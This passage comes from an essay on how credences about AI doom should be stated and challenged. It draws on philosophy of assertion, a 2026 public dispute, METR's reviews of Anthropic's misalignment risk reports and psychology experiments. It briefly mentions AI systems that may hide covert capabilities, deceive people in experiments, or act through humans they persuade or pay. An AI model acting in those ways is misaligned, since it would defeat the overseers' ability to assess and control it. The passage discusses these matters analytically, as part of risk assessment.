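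Many philosophers also hold that you know something only if you couldn't easily have been wrong about it. This condition is hard to apply to a credence. Someone who says "I probably lost the lottery" surely knows that she probably lost, even though her ticket could easily have won. Moss tries to get this result by arguing that whether the speaker knows this depends on how we describe the possibility in which the ticket wins. MacFarlane thinks Moss would do better to look for another way to exclude luck.

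For doom, one sensible test is whether Alice could easily have reached a very different figure from the same evidence. Paul Christiano has said that he might give 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next without learning anything new. Someone whose credence really moved like that wouldn't know that doom was 33 percent likely on the day she said so, but she might know that it was more than 5 percent likely.

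### What "I think" does to the requirement

A credence report may require more than it seems to. It is about the speaker, but people often talk about themselves to make a point about something else. *Parenthetical verbs* (Urmson, 1952) examines verbs such as "believe" and "suppose", which speakers can insert into a sentence that would be complete without them, as in "Jane, I believe, left the party." Urmson held that such a verb helps the listener judge how far to rely on what the speaker is saying, and isn't itself part of what is said.

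Benton and van Elswyk call this hedging. They show that the same words can hedge a claim in one conversation and be part of the claim in another. If someone asks who left the party and hears "Jane probably left", a person who knows that only Jack left can reply "that's false", because the answer was a cautious claim about who left. If the question was who *probably* left, the answer is a claim about a probability, and to deny it a person would have to argue that Jane was unlikely to have left.

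In "I think there is a 20 percent chance of doom", the figure is hard to hear as a hedge. "Probably" can soften a prediction because the speaker leans towards it, but a speaker who gives doom a 20 percent chance leans against it. The 20 percent is therefore part of the claim, and "I think" hedges that claim. If Benton and van Elswyk are right, the speaker presents herself as being in a weaker position than knowledge, and is responsible only for being in that position. She doesn't have to know that the probability is 20 percent, but she does have to believe it on some reasonable grounds. Benton and van Elswyk suggest that she isn't strictly asserting the hedged claim, which is why the knowledge norm doesn't forbid what she says.

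Philosophers also disagree about whether "I think" describes the speaker's mind when it is used as a hedge. Goodman, in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*, argues that it does. If someone says "I think that Djokovic will win", even as a hedge, other people can then report that *she thinks* he will win. The mixed form can therefore require a speaker both to have the belief and to have grounds for it.

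"My p(doom) is 20 percent" isn't a hedge of this kind, since nobody can insert it into another sentence as they can "I believe". But it can still suggest something about the danger. Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln asked the congressman Thaddeus Stevens whether a senator would steal. Stevens supposedly replied, "He would not steal a red-hot stove." The literal claim was about the stove, but Stevens's point was that the senator was a thief. Clarke argues that whether such a remark is acceptable depends on the point, not the literal claim.

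If a legislator asks Carol how dangerous AI is and she replies "my p(doom) is 20 percent", her answer is relevant only if the legislator can learn something about AI from her credence, so she implies that she has grounds for it. She knows that what she says is true, so she satisfies the norm of assertion. But she misleads the legislator unless she adds that she has almost no evidence. At a dinner where everyone is giving a personal number, the same sentence answers a question about Carol, and nobody would assume that she had studied the matter.

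Even when Carol is speaking to the legislator, reporting her credence requires less of her than asserting the probability. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that hedging reduces the speaker's responsibility and changes what listeners are entitled to believe on her word. The same seems true of a credence report. The legislator can reasonably conclude that Carol takes the danger seriously, but he would be rash to adopt her 20 percent as his own.

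### If assertion requires only a best guess

The two sentences would differ less if asserting the bare claim required less than Williamson thinks. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue that people may assert whatever they believe, and that belief takes much less confidence than most philosophers suppose. In one example, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. If someone asks who will win, it seems fine to answer "It'll be Claire", though her chance is only one in four. Mandelkern and Dorst also observe that people normally invite assertions by asking "What do you think?", which would be a strange way to ask for knowledge.

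They use a game show to attack the argument that, because "It is raining but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong, people should assert only what they know. The host asks a contestant when the Seven Years' War began. She says she doesn't know, the host tells her to guess, and she answers "The war started in 1760." (It started in 1756.) Her answer was proper, although everyone had just heard her say that she didn't know. Yet she still couldn't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." If that sentence is bad only because she lacks knowledge, her answer should have been equally bad. "The war started in 1760, but I wouldn't bet my life on it" also sounds wrong, and nobody thinks people should assert only what they would bet their lives on.

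Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers must *act* as if they were certain while asserting something, even if they admit doubt before or afterwards. They concede that they can't explain why such a rule would exist.

Defenders of the knowledge norm can say that the contestant was guessing, and that a guess isn't an assertion. Benton and van Elswyk treat guessing as a separate kind of act with a lower standard. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that their opponents need some way to tell assertions from guesses that doesn't already assume that assertions require more. That demand is fair, but speakers of the bare sentence about doom have a more practical problem, because their listeners may not recognise it as a guess. On a podcast where the host asks every guest for a number, they probably will. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that the standard rises in other settings, and that witnesses under oath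 shouldn't say whatever they happen to think. An expert who tells a parliamentary committee that the probability of doom is 20 percent can't later defend herself by saying it was her best guess, unless she said so at the time.

Even this weak norm can permit the credence report and forbid the bare claim. On Mandelkern and Dorst's account, you should say the strongest thing you believe about the question, and you believe whatever follows from your best guess at the answer. Alice thinks the objective chance of doom is more likely to be 5 percent than 65 percent. Her best guess is therefore 5 percent, and she may say "the chance of doom is 5 percent". She may not say that it is 20 percent, because she is certain that it isn't, but she may report 20 percent as her credence.

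### "My credence is 20 percent, but the probability is 2 percent"

If the two sentences have different requirements, a speaker might be able to give a different number in each. Whether "my credence is 20 percent, but the probability is 2 percent" makes sense depends on what "the probability" means.

If "the probability" means the objective chance, a speaker whose credence differs from the chance she states is violating the Principal Principle, unless she has better information. For example, after a coin has landed, she could say that the chance of heads was 50 percent but that she is 90 percent confident it landed heads, because she heard her friend cheer. It is hard to see what comparable information she could have about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

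On Mandelkern and Dorst's view, Alice may say "my credence in doom is 20 percent", and she may separately assert her best guess about the chance, "the chance of doom is 5 percent", but she can't assert both together. When she asserts that the chance is 5 percent, she has to act as if she were certain of it, and a person who was certain of it would be 5 percent confident of doom. She can say "my credence is 20 percent, though the chance is probably 5 percent", because "probably" expresses her uncertainty about the chance, which explains why her credence differs from 5 percent.

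If the probability is evidential, the sentence makes sense when the speaker means the probability given only some of the evidence. An employee who has seen worrying test results could say it about the published evidence. If she means all her evidence, she is admitting that her confidence doesn't fit that evidence, like the agent in Schwarz's blog post who is confident of something she considers improbable. She might know that both halves of the sentence are true, in which case she has broken no norm of assertion, and any fault is in how she forms her credences.

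On the expressivist reading, she reports a credence of 20 percent and then expresses one of 2 percent. Her statement isn't strictly a contradiction, but no coherent state of mind would fit it. If "the probability of doom" just meant "my credence in doom", her statement would be as plainly contradictory as "my credence is 20 percent and my credence is 2 percent." People can usually make some sense of what she says, which counts against that meaning.

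A flat prediction followed by a probability can also sound odd. An optimist with a 20 percent credence in doom might want to say "AI won't kill us, and there's an 80 percent chance that it won't." Moss's example is "Jones smokes and it's .9 likely that she smokes." She thinks a plain statement such as "Jones smokes" normally means it is close to certain that Jones smokes, just as "it's 3:00" normally means it is close to 3:00. When the speaker adds a precise figure, listeners interpret the plain statement more strictly, as a stronger claim than the figure supports. Dario Amodei avoided this problem by saying the good outcome was only his guess before he gave a figure for the risk.

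### A speaker at 50 percent who says 20 percent

Dana works on safety at an AI company and is 50 percent confident of doom. She wants to sound moderate, so she tells an audience that the figure is 20 percent. On the usual definition, people lie when they assert something they believe is false, typically to deceive.

If a speaker who is about 50 percent confident of doom says "my p(doom) is 20 percent", she is lying. She knows roughly how confident she is, and 20 percent is too far from 50 to count as loose speech. It would be a lie even if the evidence supported a probability of exactly 20 percent, because she made no claim about the evidence.

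"The probability of doom is 20 percent" may be merely misleading. Suppose the audience has asked what the published research shows. Dana sincerely believes that it supports doom to degree 0.2, and she is more confident of doom herself only because of confidential test results. She believes what she says, and it may well be true. But her listeners will naturally assume that a safety expert who says 20 percent is about 20 percent confident herself, and she is relying on them to do so. If she added "on the published evidence, though I'm more worried than that", she would no longer be misleading them.

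The bare sentence is also a lie if the speaker thinks that all her evidence together supports 50 percent and knows that the audience takes her to be speaking about all of it.

It is also possible to mislead people about a chance without lying. Suppose Dana gives a weight of 5/8 to the possibility that the objective chance of doom is 20 percent, and 3/8 to the possibility that doom is certain. Her credence is then

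0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5

Her best guess is that the chance is 20 percent, so on Mandelkern and Dorst's account she may say so. Under the knowledge norm she may not, because she doesn't know that the chance is 20 percent. She isn't lying on either view, since she considers 20 percent the figure most likely to be correct, but she is misleading her listeners if she lets them think she is only 20 percent confident of doom.

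An expressivist who thinks that only sentences with ordinary truth conditions can be lies would have to call Dana's bare assertion insincere, like a faked groan, rather than a lie. The case is easier for Moss, because on her view Dana asserts something she doesn't believe, namely that doom is 20 percent likely, and wants her audience to believe it. That is close enough to an ordinary lie that it would be odd to judge it less harshly.

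Dana would find it harder to defend "I think there is a 20 percent chance of doom." The listeners who asked about the published research could hear the bare sentence as a summary of it, but "I think" marks the figure as her own view. Unless she makes clear that she is talking only about the published evidence, they will take it as her overall judgement of the risk, and she doesn't believe the risk is 20 percent.

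## Which challenges does each sentence have to answer?

Some objections to Dana's 20 percent make sense after only one of the two sentences. Speakers often say "my p(doom) is 20 percent" to avoid having to prove the number. The first-person wording does spare them some questions, but it makes one challenge more damaging and doesn't affect others.

| Reply | After "the probability of doom is 20 percent" | After "my p(doom) is 20 percent" |
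|---|---|---|
| "That's false" | Denies that the probability is 20 percent | Accuses her of misreporting her own confidence |
| "How do you know?" | Asks what puts her in a position to know the figure | Sounds odd, because it asks how she knows her own mind |
| "Why do you think so?" or "Why so high?" | Asks for her evidence | Asks for her reasons for being that confident |
| "Do you really believe that?" | Questions her sincerity, though the claim could be true anyway | Questions whether what she said is true |
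| "You have no business being that confident" | Fits | Fits |
| "You should not say that in public" | Fits | Fits |

Bob can defend the reply "That's false" to the bare sentence by arguing about AI, but to defend the same reply to the credence report he has to argue about Dana, perhaps by producing an email in which she wrote 50 percent. If she uses the mixed form, "I think there is a 20 percent chance", he can dispute either the chance or whether she thinks so. People will take the answer "No, there isn't" to be about the chance. But if he answers "my p(doom) is 20 percent" with "No, it isn't", he is contradicting her about her own p(doom).

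The question "Do you really believe that?" is a more serious challenge to the credence report. If Dana says "My p(doom) is 20 percent" and then admits that she isn't 20 percent confident, what she said was false. If she says "The probability of doom is 20 percent" and then admits that she doesn't believe it, she was insincere, but the figure could still be correct.

A listener who tells Dana "You have no business being that confident" has usually accepted that she reported her credence accurately. He is criticising the credence itself, so she can't answer him by saying that she was only reporting it. He may think the credence is too high or too low. Someone who is 20 percent confident of doom is 80 percent confident that it won't happen, and Eliezer Yudkowsky would presumably find that much too confident. The listener may also mean that nobody with so little evidence should have a definite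 figure.

### Why "How do you know?" sounds odd

Someone who asks "How do you know?" assumes that the speaker has presented herself as knowing something. Defenders of the knowledge norm cite as evidence how readily people ask this after a flat assertion. But when Dana reports a credence, she presents herself as knowing only how confident she is. Taken literally, the question is then how she knows that she is 20 percent confident and not 10 or 30. In conversation we normally treat a speaker as the authority on her own mind, so this sounds about as strange as asking someone who says she is hungry how she knows. It can still be a good question, since people do misjudge their own credences.

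The difference is clearest if Dana is asked how she knows and answers "I don't." If she said "the probability of doom is 20 percent", that answer amounts to taking the claim back, or at least admitting that it was a guess. But if she said "my p(doom) is 20 percent", she can admit that she doesn't know the probability of doom without taking anything back.

If Bob asks Dana "Why so high?", he accepts that she is 20 percent confident of doom and wants her reasons. He doesn't presuppose that she knows anything about doom. He can ask for reasons because people have reasons for their credences, but not for hunger or headaches. If Dana says that her headache is bad and Bob asks why, he wants a cause, such as too little sleep. Too little sleep could also cause her to be 20 percent confident of doom, but if she gave that as her answer, she would be admitting that she ought to be less confident.

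She can also answer "Why so high?" more easily than "How do you know?" She can say that companies are racing each other and that nobody has shown how to control systems much more capable than people. Those are reasons to be more worried than Bob, even if they don't settle whether the figure should be 20 percent or 12. She can't reasonably say "No reason, it's just my number." A strict subjectivist might accept that answer if her credences were coherent, but hardly anyone in the AI debate talks as if reasons were optional.

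People sometimes respond to a credence report with "How do you know?" when they mean "What are you basing that on?" The legislator who asked Carol how dangerous AI is could fairly ask her "How do you know?" in that sense, and she would be dodging the question if she replied that she is the best judge of her own confidence.

### The dispute of September 2026

In the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, people raised nearly all of these challenges, starting with sincerity. Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour the dominant companies. Huamani's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported in general terms that sceptics also saw such warnings as a way to make the products seem all-powerful.

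Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a claim about what they believe, so if they were only advertising, it would be false however dangerous AI is. Coxon anticipated that objection and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe" was a response to the same suspicion. Stressing that the belief is sincere does not answer someone who asks how they know AI is this dangerous.

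Coxon also offered some evidence that he was sincere. He told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Employees have to stay six months for their equity to vest, and he had been there four, according to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026). He still held equity in OpenAI, but accusing that company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise its value. This makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a salesman, but it is weaker evidence about the colleagues whose beliefs he was reporting. Better evidence about them comes from Axios' reporters, who had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened.

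Hubinger's first-person wording helped him most against the columnist M. G. Siegler. In *AI's "No Fate" Future* (Siegler, 2026), Siegler wrote that he wasn't "saying they're wrong", only that "I don't believe they actually know." This is "How do you know?" as a statement. Hubinger had written "I personally think", so he could agree with all of this and keep his figure. According to Siegler, Yann LeCun considers the whole thing "bullshit". Even if LeCun is right about AI, Hubinger could keep his figure as a report of what he thinks, because LeCun's being right wouldn't show that Hubinger had misdescribed his own opinion.

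But Siegler also questioned where the opinion came from. He pointed out that many of the people warning about AI have ties to the Rationalist movement, which has expected something like this for decades, and that they chose to work in AI because they already feared it. This is a cause of their opinion, whereas "Why do you think so?" is normally a request for a reason. If Hubinger would have ended up above 10 percent whatever the evidence had been, other people can learn very little from his credence. A credence report is especially exposed to this challenge, because a listener who hears only the number has to rely on the speaker's judgement. Someone who publishes an argument for a bare claim gives readers something they can check without knowing who wrote it. Being biased doesn't make a person wrong, and Siegler said the same about LeCun's long-standing doubts about language models.

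### Gold and Cantrill

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), Jake Gold, an engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, acknowledged that the figures are "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment" but still objected to people publishing them. He argued that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate backed by evidence. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. During the Covid pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms.

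Hubinger can't answer Gold by saying "I was only reporting my credence", because Gold had already accepted that. He could answer by adding what the number leaves out, for instance that he didn't calculate it and that other researchers give very different ones. Experiments would have to test whether listeners draw the inference Gold describes, but it is easy to believe that a job title has this effect.

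Gold's claim that the number has "no evidence behind it" is weaker. A person can have evidence for a figure that doesn't come from a dataset or a model. Hubinger gave a reason in the same post, which was that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. That is a real reason for worry, though it doesn't explain why the figure should be above 10 percent rather than above 3. Gold also pointed out that Hubinger and Coxon each had less than a decade of professional experience. But if no established field exists, as he says, it isn't clear that another twenty years in computing would have made them better at predicting extinction.

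Bryan Cantrill, a computer engineer, objected that such statements spread fear. He opened *The contagion of fear* (2026), a post on his blog The Observation Deck, by confessing to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends ran into a packed computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People pulled out cables, switched computers off and lost their work in the week before finals. When the pranksters tried to explain, some of the victims didn't believe them. Cantrill concluded that the public trusts experts, and that fear spreads faster than any evidence that comes after it.

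The comparison is somewhat unfair to Hubinger and Coxon because the students knew there was no virus, whereas Cantrill doesn't accuse Coxon of pretending. He thinks Coxon is gripped by fear and probably caught it from somebody else. Somebody should shout if a building is on fire, so whether a sincere expert should keep quiet about something frightening depends on how good his grounds are. Cantrill's case for silence therefore needs his other complaint, that Coxon and Hubinger hadn't produced evidence to match "the most extraordinary" claims a technologist can make. In both his post and Gold's, the objection to making the claim in public depends on the objection that the speaker's confidence is unjustified, and putting the claim in the first person doesn't answer either objection.

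Cantrill also changed the wording. He said both men claimed that the probability of AI killing everyone in the next ten years is above 10 percent, which is a bare probability assertion. Hubinger had written "I personally think", and Coxon gave no figure in the posts that Maxwell quotes. It is natural to demand proof of a bare assertion, and Cantrill did. Saying "I think" can keep that demand away only if critics include the phrase when they repeat the claim.

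One part of Cantrill's post is about AI rather than about who is allowed to state a number, and it would have been just as relevant if he had quoted Hubinger exactly. He argued that engineering takes more than intelligence, because it requires people to act in the physical world. He wrote that robots can't do this today, and that AI has only as much power over physical systems as people allow it. If this is a good argument that doom is less likely than Hubinger thinks, Hubinger should lower his credence, and if he doesn't, Cantrill can fairly ask "Why so high?" Hubinger might reply that AI doesn't need robots if it can persuade or pay people to act for it.

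A first-person statement can also invite a challenge that has nothing to do with evidence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport accepted that the Anthropic researchers meant what they said. He doesn't believe that the AI agents they are worried about can become superintelligent on their own, but he was stunned that people were publicly saying they believed their own product might kill everyone, and then carrying on. The more convincingly Hubinger shows that he means it, the harder it is for him to explain why he still works at Anthropic, a problem that an outside academic who gives the same figure doesn't have.

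Samuel Marks gave a general answer in his own thread, attributing the companies' behaviour to commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build AI first. These motives explain why people who fear AI keep building it, but only the belief about other developers could justify doing so.

### Do such numbers have any basis?

Gold's complaint is a version of an older, more general one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases of the same kind, or derive it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no well-tested theory, so forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can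 measure how good a person's judgement is about events that are very rare or have never happened.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* bases the complaint on what p(doom) is about. It starts with John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before the age of six. Anyone could check his calculations, and the next year's records could prove him wrong. The essay then asks readers to imagine a roomful of cardiologists with the same training and the same scans, whose estimates of a patient's probability of heart failure range from 0.1 to 99 percent. We would start to doubt the cardiologists rather than conclude that the case was difficult.

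The comparison with cardiologists is a good reason not to adopt any single researcher's figure just because he is a researcher, but it describes the field less accurately. The cardiologists are judging one condition in one patient, whereas AI researchers don't all have the same evidence and often have different outcomes and periods in mind. The figures near 100 percent are also far from the median in the 2023 survey of researchers.

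A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem either. When superforecasters say 17 percent about hundreds of events, roughly 17 percent of those events happen. But they earn that record on questions with short horizons and many precedents, and the institute doubts that it carries over to an event with neither. Borrowing a point from the philosopher Alan Hájek, the institute adds that Dana has to decide what kind of event doom is before she can judge how likely it is. It could be a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different number, and she has no principled way to choose. This is a problem for her credence as much as for any claim about frequencies, and it makes "Why so high?" much harder to answer than it looks. She can point to experiments in which AI systems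 deceive people, but there is no tested model for deriving a probability of extinction from those results.

The institute's most important argument is against retreating to the first person. If Dana says that she is only expressing a degree of personal belief, she can't be refuted, but she is also no longer telling anyone about the world. Suppose her p(doom) is 30 percent. AI could go well or badly, and both outcomes are compatible with that number, so neither would show that she was wrong.

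The last point is true of any probability between 0 and 100 percent for a single event, including tomorrow's rain, but a weather forecaster soon makes hundreds more forecasts. A credence report can still tell us something about the world. If an engineer says she is only 60 percent confident that a bridge will hold, she is talking about herself, but we should still stay off the bridge, because her confidence depends on what she knows about bridges. The institute has shown that we have little reason to think anyone's confidence about doom is as dependable as the engineer's.

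It also describes credences in two incompatible ways. It first calls a subjective probability the "rational belief one holds in a proposition given the available evidence", then says that a person's probabilities need only be consistent with one another. If consistency is enough, nobody can fault a p(doom) of 99 percent, and the cardiologists have done nothing wrong either. "You have no business being that confident" is a fair challenge if a credence must also be rational given the evidence, and people who hold some of the figures from 0 to 99 percent can't answer it. The cardiologist example works only under this stricter requirement.

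### What the numbers are good for

Defenders of p(doom) mostly don't claim that anyone can prove a figure. Liron Shapira, who asks the guests on his show Doom Debates for theirs, defends the question as a quick way to find out where somebody stands. When Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Shapira thought the argument became much clearer once they had given their numbers, which were above 90 percent for Tegmark and below 0.1 percent for Ball. Shapira believes that this gap explains most of their disagreement about policy. Their policy views could instead have influenced their numbers, since someone who dislikes regulation has a motive to settle on a low figure, but the audience learned something important either way.

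Shapira claims only that a guest's answer to the p(doom) question gives him roughly one bit of information, which is whether the guest considers doom a real possibility or is very sure one way or the other. He grants that if everybody were between 10 and 90 percent, arguing over 30 or 70 would be a waste of time. But he estimates that more than a third of his guests reject that range or get stuck on what a probability is.

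Words would often hide this. Gold asks people to warn the public without numbers, using sentences such as "Of course AI poses serious risks." That sentence asserts a danger without an "I think", so he can equally be asked how he knows. It is also hard to tell how worried he is, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could call the risk serious, and so could someone who puts it at one in three. Nobody could tell from Sundar Pichai's "pretty high" whether he agreed with Hubinger.

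Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a related case in 2024 in a defence of what he called non-frequentist probabilities, meaning probabilities for events that won't be repeated. He argued that people already call such events "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and that a number expresses the same judgement more conveniently. He also denied that giving a probability means claiming to have a lot of information. The right figure for heads is 50 percent if you know that a coin is fair, and it is still 50 percent if you know only that the coin is biased, but not which way. On this view, Gold is mistaken about what a number implies. Gold can reply that he was describing what the public takes a number to imply. A speaker can satisfy both of them by giving the number and saying how much evidence she has for it.

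Some people offer to stop calling these figures probabilities and to use a made-up word like "shmrobability" instead. The Cosmos Institute rightly objects that if the number is only a rough heuristic, people should stop multiplying it by the value of humanity's future to decide how to spend money, or else defend it like any other input. This objection doesn't apply to Shapira's use of the numbers, because Tegmark's figure helps people understand Tegmark even if it has no basis. But anyone who uses his figure in a budget is treating it as the probability of doom, and has to answer "How do you know?" for him.

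### When METR agreed with Anthropic but not with its case

Companies face the same challenges when they describe the risks of their own products. In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend.

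Anthropic put its main claims in the bare form in its *Risk Report* (2026), whose headings include "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Words like "unlikely" weaken these claims but don't turn them into reports of what anyone at Anthropic believes. Anthropic mentions belief only when discussing limitations, where it concedes that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) introduces its verdict of "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" with "We conclude that". This isn't much of a hedge either, because someone who says "I conclude" presents the claim as the result of an argument and so invites people to examine that argument.

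METR did so for the August report. In October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

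METR's challenge to Anthropic was "How do you know?" rather than "That's false". It complained that Anthropic hadn't shown enough to justify being confident. The two challenges are independent, so a company can't answer "How do you know?" by pointing out that the reviewer shares its conclusion. If Anthropic had written only "our credence in a catastrophe is low", METR could have accepted that as a true report but would have learned nothing about whether the safeguards work, and a regulator would soon have wanted more.

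METR offered only a best guess, which is a weaker commitment than Anthropic made in its headings. METR had reason to be cautious. It described its review as "relatively lightweight", worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Earlier in the year, METR had reached a similar split verdict on a different danger, AI automating research and development. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was very low, but in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* it wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR agreed because of other evidence, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. A reader without that other evidence therefore could not justifiably accept the claim based on Anthropic's argument, although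 METR thought the claim was true.

It is harder to say what would have shown Anthropic's claim to be false, because "low" has no figure attached. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Hubinger's ">10%" at least rules out 5 percent. Anthropic and METR could have agreed that the risk was low without noticing that they had different probabilities in mind.

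## Do listeners take the two wordings differently?

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested a test of where people think an uncertainty comes from. If "the probability is" sounds natural, people think the uncertainty lies in the world, as with the result of a football match. If "my probability is" sounds more natural, they think it lies in their own minds, as when someone isn't sure she got a quiz question right. The two sentences about doom use these same two wordings. But Kahneman and Tversky appealed only to their readers' intuitions, as Fox and Ülkümen (2017) point out in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*.

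Psychologists have since run experiments on wordings like these. Most compared "I am 60 percent certain" with "it is 60 percent certain" or "there is a 60 percent probability", rather than "my probability" with "the probability", so those results apply to the doom sentences only by analogy.

### "There is a 60 percent probability, but I am 70 percent certain"

In 2016 Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen, psychologists in Norway, published five studies of how people understand such phrases. According to Fox and Ülkümen, two of the studies changed only the subject of the sentence, comparing "I am X percent certain" with "it is X percent certain". Two others also replaced "certain" with "probability", comparing "I am X percent certain" with "there is an X percent probability". The fifth used all three wordings and got similar results for the two impersonal ones.

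People who read estimates of how long a task would take considered the impersonal ones more reliable. In *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017), participants thought 60 percent was enough to advise a patient to take a new treatment if the wording was impersonal, but wanted about 69 percent if it was "I am certain". They also wanted a higher figure from a first-person speaker before giving advice about exam revision.

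In the football conversations, participants supplied the numbers themselves. On average, they expected the number after "I am" to be about 10 percentage points higher than the number after "there is", and Juanchich and colleagues cite averages of 57 and 45 percent. This fits the thresholds for giving advice. Suppose the same evidence would lead a fan to say either "I am 70 percent certain" or "there is a 60 percent probability". Then a fan who says "I am 60 percent certain" probably has weaker evidence than one who says "there is a 60 percent probability".

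Participants also thought that the first-person speakers cared more about who won. But Juanchich and colleagues point out that the first-person statements contained higher numbers as well as a different pronoun, so participants may have been responding to the better odds the speaker gave the team.

The evidence is less clear on whether listeners thought speakers who used the impersonal wording knew more. Løhre and Teigen (2023), in *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, summarise their earlier work as showing that listeners did, but according to Juanchich and colleagues, only one of three studies found a significant difference in perceived knowledge.

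### When people say "I am" and when they say "it is"

Juanchich and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the pronoun by leaving out numbers and using only phrases built on the word "certain", such as "I am not certain" and "it is not certain". In their first experiment, 212 people recruited online chose the phrase that best fitted a situation. 61 percent of them chose a phrase with "I am" to describe an 83 percent chance with a die, compared with 40 percent for a 50 percent chance.

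People may therefore prefer to use the first person when they are fairly confident. But the high chance was paired with "quite certain" and the medium one with "not certain", so participants may just have disliked admitting that they themselves were not certain, as Juanchich and colleagues acknowledge.

They found a stronger effect in conversation, where people copied each other's pronouns. In one task, people had to contradict another speaker about whether a student called Laura would pass her exam. Of those replying to "I am", 64 percent used "I am", and of those replying to "it is", 70 percent used "it is". A podcast host who asks "What's your p(doom)?" is therefore likely to hear "my p(doom) is" in reply. The guest's wording may reflect the question more than the guest's view of what a probability is.

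In the second experiment, 131 students at a Norwegian university chose the version of each of ten sentences that sounded more natural to them. They chose "I am" 88 percent of the time for facts that anyone could look up, such as whether Lithuania is south of Latvia, 64 percent for future events that people can partly predict, and 37 percent for questions that nobody can settle. Only two sentences were of this last kind, one about Robin Hood and one about life on other planets, and the students split almost evenly between the two wordings for the one about planets.

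So people who think research could help predict doom should lean towards "I am uncertain", and those who think it is unknowable towards "it is uncertain". Participants in the AI debate disagree about this, which might be one reason both forms are common.

### What listeners infer from the pronoun

In their third experiment, Juanchich and colleagues asked 256 native French speakers to judge predictions about German football by a man called Leo. Some read "I am almost certain" that a team would win, and others read "it is almost certain". Participants found the impersonal predictions more informative and thought Leo had relied more on statistics to make them, but overall they did not judge him significantly more knowledgeable. Both wordings conveyed the same probability of winning. Participants chose which of two links to follow, though, so the researchers did not control who read which version.

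The fourth experiment varied the speaker's expertise. Eighty-one psychology students read predictions by Miro, who either had watched every match for five years or hardly knew the league. They judged the expert more knowledgeable when he said "I am" and the novice more knowledgeable when he said "it is". They were also somewhat keener to bet on each speaker's predictions in that wording, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment had only about 20 people in each group, so it is weak evidence for Juanchich and colleagues' advice that experts speak in the first person.

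Participants also judged how wrong Miro would be if the team lost and how much people could blame him for a losing bet. The pronoun made no significant difference to either judgment. This result doesn't suggest that saying "my p(doom)" makes someone seem less wrong later, though such a small experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Craig Fox and Bertram Malle reported a similar pattern for expertise in an unpublished 1997 paper, which Juanchich and colleagues describe. Most participants preferred to follow a professor who said she was "sure", but an undergraduate who spoke of a "chance". In another task, people chose between two houses in an earthquake zone. An expert said "I am 95% sure" that one would withstand an earthquake and "I believe there is a 95% chance" that the other would. Between 60 and 70 percent chose the house described with "sure". Both sentences contain "I",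 so the pronoun can't explain that preference.

### "Sure" and "chance"

Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) examined this difference in six studies, reported in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*. They distinguished confidence words ("sure", "certain", "confident") from likelihood words ("chance", "probability", "likely"). They expected people to use confidence words when they could in principle know the answer, and likelihood words when the outcome seemed partly random. They began most of their likelihood sentences with "I think" or "I'd say" so that the pronoun "I" would not distinguish them from the confidence sentences.

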